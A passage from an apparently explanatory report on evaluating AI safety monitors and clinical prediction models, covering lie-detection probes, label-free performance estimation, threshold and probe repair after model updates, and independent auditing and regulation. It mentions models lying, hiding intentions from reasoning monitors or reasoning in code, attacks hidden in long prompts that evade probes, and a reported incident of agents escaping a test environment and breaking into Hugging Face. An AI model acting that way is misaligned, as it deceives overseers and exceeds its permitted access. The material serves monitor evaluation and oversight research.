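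| Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B | 0.60 → 0.98 | 0.81 → 0.95 | 0.78 → 0.68 |

Several of the figures fell with the newer model, although it was more capable in every row and the researchers had retrained the probes for each model. A general trend across 31 models is therefore a poor guide to what will happen at the next upgrade. The judge's figures changed little in the first two rows, but those models were not instructed to hide their intentions in their reasoning.

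Later models could become harder to read in several ways. Hollinsworth and colleagues point to incidents in which developers accidentally trained models on the contents of their reasoning, which can teach a model to leave out of its reasoning whatever lowers its score. Smith and colleagues expect that future models may be able to plan a deception without writing anything down, or may write in a code or stop reasoning in ordinary language.

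The monitor can change too. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested three commercial models from Anthropic and OpenAI as monitors. These did worse than the best open-weight models because the providers blocked many of the requests. A company that uses another developer's model as its monitor would therefore also have to retest it when that developer changes its filters.

A retest can miss the problem if the tester identifies lies by reading the model's reasoning. Suppose a model tells 100 lies and reveals 60 of them in its reasoning, and the judge catches 57 of those 60 and none of the others. The tester finds only the 60 revealed lies and calculates a sensitivity of 95%, when the true figure is 57%. If the next model reveals only 20 of its 100 lies and the judge catches 19, the tester again calculates 95%, although the true figure has fallen to 19%.

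The labels for a retest should therefore come from another source. For prompted lies, the tester can use questions that the new model answers correctly when the prompt gives it no reason to lie. For trained lies, the tester can look for signs of the hidden belief in the model's behaviour, such as its choice of feminine forms when translating into French.

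## Predicting and repairing failure at a new site with few or no labels

A hospital that installs a sepsis alarm has its patients' measurements from the first day, but staff may need weeks to work out who had sepsis. A company that launches a product receives users' prompts immediately but may never learn which were attacks. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) describes a hospital whose MRI scans follow a different protocol from the training data and which may have no expert labels. Sites like these can estimate a monitor's performance from unlabelled cases, or label a few carefully chosen cases.

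### Reweighting the old cases

Importance weighting recalculates the error rate on labelled cases from the old site, giving more weight to the kinds of case that are common at the new one. If P(*x*) and Q(*x*) are the old and new distributions of inputs, the estimate from *n* old cases is

estimated error = (1/*n*) Σ *w*(*x*ᵢ) · ℓ( *f*(*x*ᵢ), *y*ᵢ ), where *w*(*x*) = Q(*x*)/P(*x*)

Suppose that 90% of a company's old prompts are short and 10% are long, and that its monitor is wrong on 2% of the short ones and 20% of the long ones. The overall error rate is 3.8%. In a new product, half the prompts are long, so each long prompt in the old data gets a weight of 5 and each short one a weight of 0.56. The estimated error rate for the new product is 11%.

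Real inputs have too many features for this simple count. A developer can instead train a classifier, like the membership model in Debray's framework, to tell old cases from new ones. If the training data has equal numbers of each and the classifier gives a case a probability *m* of being new, that case's weight is *m*/(1 − *m*).

The method assumes covariate shift, in which the inputs change but any given input is as dangerous as before. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that most methods for estimating performance without labels share this assumption, although changes in the population and faults in the data can occur together. The method also requires every kind of new input to appear among the old cases. Reweighting Google's short training prompts could not have predicted its probes' errors on 900,000-token prompts, because the training set contained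 no prompts of that length to weight.

### Using the monitor's confidence

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, propose a method called average thresholded confidence. It needs a measure of confidence *c*(*x*), such as the probability that the model gives to its chosen answer. The developer finds the value *t* for which

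share of old cases with *c*(*x*) < *t* = error rate on old cases

and then calculates

estimated error at the new site = share of new cases with *c*(*x*) < *t*

For example, a model might be wrong on 8% of old cases, and 8% of old cases might have a confidence below 0.7. If 15% of the new cases are below 0.7, the estimated error rate is 15%.

This works if confidence falls along with accuracy. On most of the image and product-review datasets that Garg and colleagues tested, the estimates were off by an average of 1 to 5 percentage points, and on a dataset of toxic comments by about 7. The method did worst when the categories stayed the same but contained new subgroups, such as when a network trained to recognise dogs using some breeds is tested on others. The average error was then between 7 and 18 points, because the networks were often confident and wrong.

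A misuse monitor can fail in the same way. For example, a probe that averages over tokens is roughly as confident on a very long prompt that hides an attack as it is on harmless code.

### Comparing several models with one another

When accuracy on new data follows accuracy on familiar data along a line, a developer normally needs labels from the new site to find the line. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found that the share of cases on which two neural networks give the same answer often follows nearly the same line. Measuring agreement takes no labels, so the developer can:

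1. Train several networks, or save copies of one network at different stages of training.
2. Measure how often each pair agrees on old cases and on new ones.
3. Fit the line Φ⁻¹(agreement on new data) = *a* + *b* · Φ⁻¹(agreement on old data).
4. If the points lie close to the line, put each network's accuracy on old data into the same equation to estimate its accuracy on new data.

On eight datasets where the line fitted well, a refined version of this method was wrong by 0.3 to 3.9 points on average. On the tissue images of Camelyon17, agreement on old cases explained only 23% of the variation in agreement on new ones. The method's estimates there were off by 5.5 points, compared with 11.9 for average thresholded confidence. A developer with no labels could at least have seen that the fit was poor and taken it as a warning.

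The agreement line matched the accuracy line only for neural networks. For logistic regression and random forests, the two lines had different slopes and intercepts, so the method may not suit a linear probe or a sepsis model made of decision trees.

This method and average thresholded confidence both estimate accuracy, which is a poor measure for rare dangers. If one prompt in 1,000 is an attack, a monitor that never raises an alarm is 99.9% accurate.

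### Why every method needs an assumption

Garg and colleagues prove that unlabelled cases can reveal a model's accuracy at a new site only if some assumption about the shift determines P(*y* | *x*) there. Without such an assumption, different error rates can fit the same data.

Suppose that at an old hospital 100 of 1,000 patients have sepsis, and an alarm flags 80 of them and 90 of the other 900. At a new hospital it flags 310 of 1,000 patients, and staff know nothing else. Under covariate shift, a flagged patient is as likely to have sepsis as at the old hospital. Under prevalence shift, the alarm's sensitivity and false positive rate stay the same.

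| New hospital, per 1,000 patients | Covariate shift | Prevalence shift |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 163 | 300 |
| Correct alarms | 146 | 240 |
| Missed patients | 17 | 60 |
| Positive predictive value | 47% | 77% |

Both columns fit the 310 alarms exactly. More unlabelled patients would not help, but a doctor who knew roughly how common sepsis was could choose between the two columns.

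All the methods above fail if only the definition of danger changes. In the earlier example of two companies whose policies disagree on 10% of the same prompts, the importance weights are all 1, and the monitor's confidence and the rate of agreement among any set of networks stay the same, so each method would predict no change in accuracy.

### Changed inputs and lost accuracy

Many hospitals and companies run drift detectors, which raise an alarm when new inputs look different from old ones. These alarms may have little to do with the monitor's accuracy.

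Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, demonstrated this with two chest X-ray classifiers. They altered the classifiers' internal representations only in directions that the final layer does not use, so every output stayed the same. A drift detector that read the representations raised an alarm in all six tests, while one that read the outputs raised none. The researchers then changed the images in 30 ways, such as blurring or darkening them. The representation detector raised an alarm in 97% of cases and the output detector in 52%.

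The change in the average predicted probabilities best predicted how much the Brier score would worsen. The representation signals did no better than assuming an average loss every time. But one of them best predicted the loss in AUROC, so the right signal depends on which failure matters. Both classifiers were rather weak on these images, with average AUROCs below the study's standard of 0.75.

*Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* tested drift detectors on X-rays from the period when covid-19 emerged, and found that detection depended heavily on the number of images. A detector may therefore raise alarms about trivial changes at a large hospital and miss serious changes at a small one.

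Updates to the subject model are a common source of drift for language model monitors. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set the thresholds of probes that detect harmful prompts so that they flagged 1% of harmless prompts. They then replaced the subject model with an updated version without changing the probes or thresholds. The false positive rate at least doubled in ten of 18 tests and at least halved in one. The largest rise was from 1% to 15%, yet AUROC never changed by more than 0.006.

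They also compared ways of detecting the problem without new labels, using probes at many layers of the models. A rule based on AUROC caught 2% of the cases in which the false positive rate had doubled or halved. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a general check for a change in distribution, caught most of these cases but raised a false alarm in 46% of the others. The best check rescored stored harmless prompts with the new model and used the mean and standard deviation of their scores to estimate the new false positive rate. It caught 92% of these cases and raised a false alarm in 10% of the others. It did well because it estimated the false positive rate, which is what the company cares about, but it gives no information about missed attacks.

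### Running a monitor silently

A hospital can avoid many of these assumptions by running the monitor on its own patients while hiding the output from staff, which is called silent or shadow mode. The data then have the hospital's real mix of patients, equipment and working habits (*A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research*). *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a program in Britain's National Health Service that ran in silent mode before radiologists saw its results, and the findings helped the team choose the program's settings.

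Silent running also keeps the alarm from changing what doctors do, and with it the outcomes that the test depends on.

A silent test cannot establish whether the alarm is useful. *High Time for Pathology AI* notes that such a test can measure accuracy, speed and technical faults, but not whether the tool reduces pathologists' workload. A misuse monitor that runs silently also lets attacks through. A company can keep its old monitor active during the test, but if the old monitor interrupts a conversation, the new one never scores what would have followed. The test also still requires someone to label the cases.

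### Choosing which cases to label

Labelling only the alarms takes the least extra work, because staff review those anyway. This gives the positive predictive value but no information about sensitivity. Suppose a monitor raises 1,000 alarms on each of two products, and 80 are correct on each. If it missed 20 attacks on the first product and 200 on the second, its sensitivity would be 80% on the first and 29% on the second, but its positive predictive value would be 8% on both.

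Hospital records often have a similar gap. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) evaluated a model from one US intensive care unit on patients at others, where the outcome was known only if a doctor had ordered the relevant laboratory test. Correcting only for differences between the units' patients, or only for the selective testing, could give a misleading estimate of the model's performance.

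A random sample includes cases the monitor missed, but it contains very few dangerous cases. If 0.1% of prompts are dangerous, 10,000 random prompts contain about ten dangerous ones. If the monitor catches eight of the ten, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from about 44% to 97%, so labelling all 10,000 prompts would not show whether it misses half the dangerous prompts or hardly any.

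Stratified sampling makes better use of the same number of labels. The company groups its traffic by score and labels a larger share of the prompts in groups where dangerous ones are more likely. In this invented example, 1,000 of the million prompts are dangerous.

| Score | Prompts | Dangerous | Labelled | Dangerous prompts expected among those labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above the threshold | 10,000 | 800 | 500 | 40 |
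| Just below it | 40,000 | 190 | 4,500 | 21 |
| Lower | 950,000 | 10 | 5,000 | 0.05 |

Each labelled prompt stands for all the prompts it represents. If *N*ₕ is the number of prompts in group *h*, *n*ₕ the number labelled and *d*ₕ the number of those found to be dangerous, then

estimated dangerous prompts = Σ *N*ₕ · *d*ₕ/*n*ₕ

The estimated sensitivity is the share of this sum that comes from above the threshold. Its standard error is about 5 percentage points, compared with 13 for a random sample of 10,000.

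The gain depends on missed attacks scoring just below the threshold. Each labelled prompt in the bottom group represents 190 prompts, so finding a single attack there would cut the estimated sensitivity from 80% to about 68%. Even if the company found none, the group could still contain several hundred attacks. If a monitor gives some attacks very low scores, as Google's averaging probes did in long prompts, the company should also divide its traffic by length or any other feature it suspects of lowering the scores.

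### Repairs, from a new threshold to a new monitor

If the monitor turns out to work badly, the developer can change as little as the threshold or as much as the whole monitor.

| Repair | What changes | Data needed from the new site | What it cures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset the threshold | The score at which an alarm sounds | Harmless cases | Scores that have all moved up or down |
| Correct the intercept | One number added to every log-odds | A labelled random sample, or the new prevalence | Risks that are too high or too low overall |
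| Correct the intercept and slope | Two numbers | A somewhat larger labelled sample | Risks that are also too extreme or too close together |
| Refit | The weights on the same inputs | Many labelled dangerous cases | A changed relation between inputs and danger |
| Retrain | Possibly the inputs and design as well | A new training set | New kinds of case, or a new definition of danger |

**Resetting the threshold** needs few or no new labels. To restore a false positive rate of 1%, a company scores prompts it knows to be harmless and sets the threshold so that 1% of them score above it. Shire and Kim did this with stored harmless prompts in nine of their tests, and the average false positive rate returned to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target. For a new product, the harmless prompts should come from that product. The company should also use many of them, because with 1,000 prompts the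 threshold depends on the ten highest scores, and the true rate could easily be 0.5% or 1.7%.

Resetting the threshold can also reduce sensitivity. In the earlier example, harmless scores average 0, dangerous ones average 2, and a threshold of 2.33 catches 37% of dangerous cases. If harmless scores rise by 0.5 and dangerous ones don't, the new threshold is 2.83 and sensitivity falls to 20%.

**Correcting the intercept** replaces the log-odds *L* with *a* + *L*. If only the prevalence has changed, from π₁ to π₂, the developer can calculate *a* without labelling individual cases:

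*a* = ln( π₂/(1 − π₂) ) − ln( π₁/(1 − π₁) )

When prevalence falls from 10% to 2%, *a* is −1.69, and a predicted risk of 30% becomes 7%. This correction can't repair a low AUROC because it doesn't change the ranking. Nor can correcting the slope as well, with *c* + *b*·*L*, if *b* is positive.

Refitting and retraining can improve the ranking, but they require estimating many more parameters from the same labels. According to the review *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide*, simple recalibration often works about as well as a more complex revision when a model still ranks people well.

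### Comparisons in medicine

*Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys* (Ma, Jia and Zhang, 2026) measured how many labels each repair needs. The score used 14 survey answers from US school students in 2015 to estimate whether a student had reported a suicide attempt in the past year. In four later surveys, the AUROC stayed between 0.85 and 0.86, but the score overestimated the risk in three.

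The researchers repaired the score using 250 to 4,000 labelled students and tested it on other students, 50 times for each survey. With 250 labels, which included only about 19 to 27 attempts, refitting lowered the AUROC by about 0.04. Correcting the intercept gave a better AUROC and Brier score than refitting in every repetition. The next table shows how often each repair met the study's standard for good calibration with 1,000 labels.

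| Survey | Intercept | Intercept and slope | Refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 88% | 84% | 22% |
| 2019 | 80% | 76% | 54% |
| 2021 | 84% | 72% | 68% |
| 2023 | 76% | 66% | 70% |

With 2,000 labels, the intercept correction met the standard in at least 92% of repetitions. In 2021 the old score was already well calibrated, and repairing it mainly added random error. Ma and colleagues labelled students at random. They note that choosing more students with attempts could make refitting more efficient, but only if researchers record each student's chance of selection and weight the results accordingly.

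This was a favourable case for the intercept, because the slope and the ranking had barely changed. *Real world deployment of a pancreatic cancer risk model* reports that refitting a model on patients from 2018 and 2019 improved its ranking of patients from 2020. The C-index, a version of AUROC for outcomes that occur over time, rose from 0.69 to 0.81 when missing values were left unfilled, but only from 0.84 to 0.85 with the best method of filling them in. Better handling of missing data would therefore have achieved most of the improvement without refitting.

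A hospital can also choose a different repair each time its model needs one. *Comparison of Methods for Incorporating Related Data When Developing Clinical Prediction Models* describes a study by Davis and colleagues of a model that predicts kidney injury after a heart procedure. They monitored the model's performance for six years and repaired it only when tests showed it was necessary, retraining it once and recalibrating it twice. The repaired model was better calibrated than either the original or one retrained every year.

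### Comparisons on language model monitors

After the subject model is updated, the developer can also try to repair a probe by running the same unlabeled prompts through the old and new models. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, used the resulting pairs of internal states to fit a map *A* from the new states to the old ones. The old probe then takes *A*·*x* as input instead of the new state *x*.

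Duan tested frozen probes on two small language models after 12 kinds of update. Quantisation, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory, lowered the AUROC by 0.05 or more in 2% of cases. Fine-tuning did so in 43 to 54% of cases, depending on the method. Probes for private information degraded most, and those that distinguish unsafe prompts from similar but safe ones degraded least.

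In a smaller set of tests, mapping the states repaired all 111 cases that needed it. But a repair counted as successful if it recovered half of the lost AUROC or brought AUROC above 0.70, which is a low standard for a safety monitor. Shire and Kim also found that mapping did not always fix the threshold. In four of nine tests on one set of updates, even the better of two kinds of map left the false positive rate too high or too low by a factor of more than 1.5. A company that maps the states should therefore reset the threshold too.

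Training a new probe on the updated model recovered about 98% of the lost AUROC in the median case that Duan checked. The old labels can be reused if the definition of harm hasn't changed. For a new danger, the number of examples needed varies widely. In *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, cutting the training set from 590 examples to 80 lowered AUROC by a few hundredths for probes for harmful and high-stakes conversations, but by up to 0.21 for another kind of probe. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) reports that a few dangerous examples may be enough if harmless ones are plentiful. Its evidence includes spam detection, which is easy for current models, so a subtler danger might need many more.

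### Testing the repaired monitor

Any repair that uses labelled cases fits them partly by chance, so testing it on the same cases will overstate how well it works. Suppose a company has ten dangerous prompts and lowers the threshold until its monitor catches nine of them. The monitor's sensitivity on those ten is 90% because the threshold was chosen to catch nine. On new dangerous prompts from the same source, sensitivity would average 9/11, or about 82%.

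The developer should therefore set aside some labelled cases before the repair and test the repaired monitor on them, as Ma and colleagues recommend for refitting a score. The four health systems that tuned Epic's second sepsis model similarly tested it on later patients. When labels are scarce, a small repair has the further advantage of leaving more of them for the test. Refitting and retraining need the most thorough test, because they can change the ranking of cases and introduce shortcuts that the old monitor didn't have.

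## Who tests monitors independently, and with what access

A developer that tests its own monitor chooses the data, defines what counts as dangerous and decides which results to publish. Outside testers can check developers' work, but they need labelled data and enough access to the monitor.

### How often hospitals check their models

The best figures on local testing come from the American Hospital Association's yearly survey. In a 2025 *Health Affairs* paper, Paige Nong and colleagues analysed answers from more than 2,400 US hospitals in 2023. They found that 65% of hospitals used predictive models, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*. Of those hospitals, 61% had checked the models' accuracy on data from their own organisation, and 44% had checked for bias, such as a higher false positive rate for patients of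 one race.

The other 39% seem to include hospitals that had tested some of their models. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports that in 2023, 63% of hospitals with predictive models had checked all or most of them for accuracy, and another 17% had checked some or a few. Nong's 61% therefore seems to count only hospitals that had checked all or most of their models.

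By 2024, 71% of hospitals had checked all or most of their models for accuracy, and 57% had done so for bias. About 3% said they had checked none for accuracy, and 15% didn't know. Hospitals that don't know whether their models, such as sepsis alarms, have been checked are unlikely to be acting on the results.

The average also hides a widening gap. The table gives the share of hospitals that had checked most of their models for accuracy.

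| Type of hospital | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Part of a multi-hospital system | 66% | 76% |
| Independent | 44% | 41% |
| Uses Epic's record system | 69% | 80% |
| Uses another vendor's record system | 53% | 52% |
| Critical access (small and remote) | 59% | 59% |
| Not critical access | 63% | 74% |

Only about 170 of the independent hospitals in the 2024 sample used predictive models, so their small decline may be due to chance. Even so, the improvement was clearly concentrated among hospitals that already tested more.

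Nong and colleagues found that hospitals with higher profit margins and hospitals that built their own models were also more likely to test locally. They suggest that building a model and testing one take similar skills. Hospitals that relied on their record vendor's models tested less often. Epic's customers may be an exception because many also build models. In 2024, 56% of its customers with predictive models had developed some themselves, compared with 38% of other vendors' customers.

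*Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports from a 2025 survey that 69% of hospitals used predictive models. It doesn't report how many tested them, so the 2024 figures on testing appear to be the latest. The 69% isn't comparable with the 71% reported for 2024, which counted only models built into the record system and left out hospitals that answered "don't know".

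### What the surveys cannot show

The American Hospital Association's *2025 AHA Annual Survey Information Technology Supplement* (2025) asks what share of a hospital's models "have been evaluated using data from your hospital or health system". It doesn't ask how many patients the test included, how the hospital defined the outcome, what the result was or whether anything changed afterwards. A hospital could truthfully count Epic's first sepsis model as evaluated after any of the three Michigan analyses, even though their AUROCs ranged from 0.47 to 0.87.

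The words "or health system" also let a hospital answer yes when the data came from other hospitals in its network. In the nine-hospital network that used Epic's first model, one test on all the patients combined would let all nine hospitals answer yes, including the one where the alarm was barely better than guessing.

A hospital that tests a predictive model on its own patients may be doing only internal validation if it also developed the model. In 2024, half of the hospitals with predictive models used some that they had developed themselves.

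The chief information officer, who may have approved the models, usually answers the survey. Only 51% of hospitals responded in 2024. Chang and colleagues adjusted for differences such as size and ownership, but could not adjust for the possibility that hospitals with a testing programme are more willing to answer, so the true rate of testing could be lower than the survey suggests.

### What an outside tester needs

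To run an external validation, a tester needs:

- the frozen monitor, or its scores on cases that the tester has chosen
- the threshold in use
- cases from the place where the monitor will run, with labels that don't depend on the monitor's own output
- for an activation probe, the subject model's internal states on those cases.

An outsider can test a probe without seeing the model's internal states. The company can run the tester's prompts through its model and return only the probe's scores, which keeps the model secret. The scores are enough to measure the probe's sensitivity and false positive rate, but not to find out why it fails or to build a better one. The tester also has to trust that the company used the same monitor it uses on real traffic.

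In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured how much different kinds of access help. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied three resources: access, data and compute. At the lowest level of access, the auditors received only the audited model's output. Higher levels added the numerical scores behind the output, then the hidden layers one at a time, starting with the one nearest the output. Data was the number of queries or transcripts, and compute was the size of the auditor's network.

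| Audit task | Models audited | Data | What helped most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | 4 to 100 queries per estimate | Data and compute |
| Detect when a developer reports the answer to a different query | 1,500 small classifiers | 1 to 1,400 queries per model | Access |
| Detect lies | 4 language models | 100 to 3,000 transcripts per model | Access to one hidden layer |

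In the first task, with auditor networks of at least moderate size, more queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, while more access reduced it by 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so an auditor can estimate it without seeing the model's internals. A monitor's sensitivity and false positive rate are also averages of its outputs, so labelled cases probably matter more than internal access for measuring them too.

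The second task resembles checking whether a company's reported scores can be trusted. The simulated developer replaced its model's answer to a query with the answer to a similar query that the model classified the other way. An auditor that saw only the final answer had an AUROC of about 0.50, no matter how much data or compute it had. Access to the numerical scores raised this by 0.08 on average, and access to all the hidden layers raised it by a further 0.11, to an average of only about 0.69. Checking that a company is reporting honestly may therefore require deeper access than measuring error rates does, and even deep access may not be enough. But the classifiers had only five inputs each, so the figures are a poor guide to large models.

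For lie detection, the researchers used transcripts from Liars' Bench in which a model had been told either to answer truthfully or to deceive. Auditors with 3,000 transcripts and no access to hidden layers reached an average AUROC of 0.90. With access to one hidden layer, they averaged 0.92 using 100 transcripts and 0.98 using 3,000. Access to each further layer added 0.01 or less on average. The need for access varied by model. Auditors using only the text of the reply scored 0.78 on Mistral's model and 0.91 on Google's Gemma.

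Goyal and colleagues then tested the lie detectors, without retraining them, on up to three other types of lie for each model. In these, the model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question, picks a different answer from the one it gives in neutral conditions, or claims the opposite of how it has consistently described itself. With the most data and full access, the detectors' AUROC averaged 0.99 on the type of lie used in training and 0.67 on the new types.

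More transcripts and more access didn't reliably help the detectors with the new types of lies. When the detectors could read hidden layers, adding transcripts lowered the AUROC on new lies by about 0.02 on average. The decline began after about 560 transcripts, while performance on familiar lies kept improving. More access also lowered performance on the second new type, possibly because the detectors had learned details specific to the original lies. An auditor who tested only on familiar lies would have concluded that more data was improving the detectors.

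The lowest scores, 0.49 for Llama and 0.47 for Mistral, came from that second type. These appear to be the transcripts in which the UK AI Security Institute found many doubtful labels. If the institute's check of Llama's answers was right about every label, even a perfect lie detector would score only about 0.77 on those answers. Label errors could therefore explain part of the drop, but not a score as low as 0.49.

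These results suggest that access agreements should also cover test data, because an auditor who can read every layer of a model but has examples of only one kind of lie can still badly misjudge other kinds.

### Arrangements for independent testing

Hospitals can test a model together without sharing patient records. They agree on a protocol, each runs the same analysis on its own patients, and they pool only the results. Wong and colleagues did this in their test of Epic's second sepsis model at four health systems. A random-effects meta-analysis needs only each site's estimate and standard error, so keeping the records private loses little statistically. Analyzing each site separately also preserves local differences, such as the very different thresholds the four systems needed.

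The main weakness is that no site can check another's labels. Every site is also a customer of the vendor and may not want to learn that it bought a poor alarm, although these four published unflattering results. Such studies also attract hospitals with research staff and so provide little evidence about small independent hospitals.

A hospital system can instead have one team test models for all its members. This spreads the cost and probably helps explain why hospitals in systems test more. The team should report results for each hospital separately, because a model can do well on average but badly at one hospital. But a team that also chose or built the model has a reason to defend it.

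An assurance laboratory, an outside organisation that tests models for others, has more distance from that decision. It can also test competing models on the same patients, which allows a fairer comparison than figures from different studies. But a laboratory that depends on fees from developers may fear losing their business if it fails too many products, and developers may take their models to the most lenient laboratory. Charging hospitals instead, or requiring laboratories to publish every result, would reduce the problem. The patients in the laboratory's tests may still differ from those at the hospital that wants to buy the model.

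Government institutes don't depend on developers' fees and can compare several companies' systems. The UK AI Security Institute tested lie detectors on 31 open-weight models, whose internal states anyone with enough computing power can read. To test a company's private models and monitors, an institute needs the company's cooperation unless the law compels it. If that cooperation is voluntary, the institute may hesitate to publish results that would lead the company to withdraw it. Governments may also want their own country's AI companies to succeed.

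Embedded evaluators, who work inside an AI company, can have more access than other outsiders, but the company controls their working conditions. Goyal and colleagues describe an extreme example from 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Three researchers carried out the only external investigation, over six days at OpenAI's offices. They had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. The researchers were investigating an incident rather than testing a monitor, but similar limits would seriously weaken a monitor test, because testers need to choose their own prompts to search for the kinds of case on which the monitor fails.

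### What the rules require

The main US federal rule requiring developers to disclose how they test predictive tools is about to lapse. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the health department, certifies electronic record systems. In 2023, it finalised a rule that made developers of certified systems disclose 31 facts about how they built, validated and maintained each AI tool, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026). The California Attorney General's Office (2026) compared these disclosures, known as model cards, to a nutrition label. They covered who had tested a tool on external data and how it had performed. The rule did not require developers to run external tests, and those that had none could say that the information was unavailable.

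ONC proposed dropping the model cards in December 2025, as part of a plan to remove 34 of its 60 certification criteria and revise seven. In its summary of the proposal, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, ONC argued that the affected criteria covered well-established features, duplicated other rules or held back innovation. After objections, it removed only 14 criteria, but it still dropped the model cards. The stated aim of the final rule, published on 28 October 2026 as ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), is to reduce the burden on developers and providers. The rule ends both the disclosure requirements and the duty to manage risks from predictive tools from 28 December 2026 (The Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026)).

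Disclosure does not replace a local test. A hospital that read Epic's original figures on a model card without asking how Epic defined sepsis would have misjudged the model. But the card could also have shown that nobody outside the company had tested the model. Hospitals that can't run their own tests are most at risk, because they depend most on what the developer tells them.

The National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* advises developers to check their remaining obligations under customer contracts, nondiscrimination law and, where they apply, Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requirements. The FDA regulates software that counts as a medical device and can require evidence that it works. However, since 2016 the law has exempted some software that supports clinicians' decisions, if the clinicians can review the basis for its advice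 themselves. FDA review therefore doesn't cover every predictive tool, and evidence that satisfies the agency may not predict how a tool will perform at a particular hospital.

Rules for frontier AI companies cover monitors even less. California's SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents". Goyal and colleagues note that the definition is narrow, centring on death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. They add that the Hugging Face break-in did not meet it. A company that found that its misuse monitor missed most attacks in long prompts would not have to report that alone as an incident. The law also requires large developers to publish how they use third parties to assess their safeguards against catastrophic risks. These assessments could include tests of monitors, but the law doesn't require a company to commission such tests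 or disclose a monitor's error rates.

The news agency ANI reported that in September 2026 Anthropic committed to hosting embedded evaluators and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. Such evaluators could test monitors on real traffic, which almost no outsider can do now. But a general promise to host evaluators doesn't guarantee that they will get the monitor's scores and threshold, a random sample of traffic to label, or permission to publish what they find.

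### Should local testing be compulsory?

The case for a legal duty to test locally rests on how much performance varies from one hospital to another. Even with results from nine hospitals, Epic's first sepsis model could still have been useless at a tenth or as good as Epic claimed, and neither Epic nor another hospital could have said which. Hospitals also can't rely on noticing missed cases in daily use.

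The objection to having hospitals test models themselves is that small hospitals can't afford it. Nong points out that they tend to buy off-the-shelf models designed for patients who may be very different from their own. Small hospitals therefore most need to test their models but are least able to. If the law required testing, some might give up useful models.

Besides lacking money, small hospitals may have too few cases to finish testing a model before its vendor replaces it. If a hospital admits 1,000 patients a year and 4% develop sepsis, it would need about six years to collect the roughly 246 cases required to estimate a sensitivity of 80% to within five percentage points. Epic released the second version of its sepsis model four years after the first.

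A small test can still detect a serious failure. If an alarm caught 32 of one year's 40 cases, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity would run from about 65% to 90%. If it caught 13, a sensitivity close to the 33% found at Michigan, the interval would run from about 20% to 48%. The hospital couldn't distinguish a good alarm from a slightly better one, but it could tell that an alarm that caught 13 was missing at least half of the cases.

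A reasonable rule would therefore require less of small hospitals and more of vendors. In 2024, 80% of hospitals with predictive models used some from their record vendor. These vendors could build a standard test into their software. Each hospital would run the model silently, have staff label a sample of patients, and share only the results. Pooling results from similar small hospitals could then give a useful estimate within a year or two. Someone other than the vendor should write the protocol, since choosing which scores to count can decide the result.

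The cost objection is much weaker for a large AI company, which has millions of prompts and can pay people to label a sample. It applies more to a small firm that buys a guard model for its own chatbot. That firm may see too few attacks to measure how often the monitor misses them, but it can label a few thousand ordinary prompts and count how many the monitor wrongly flags.
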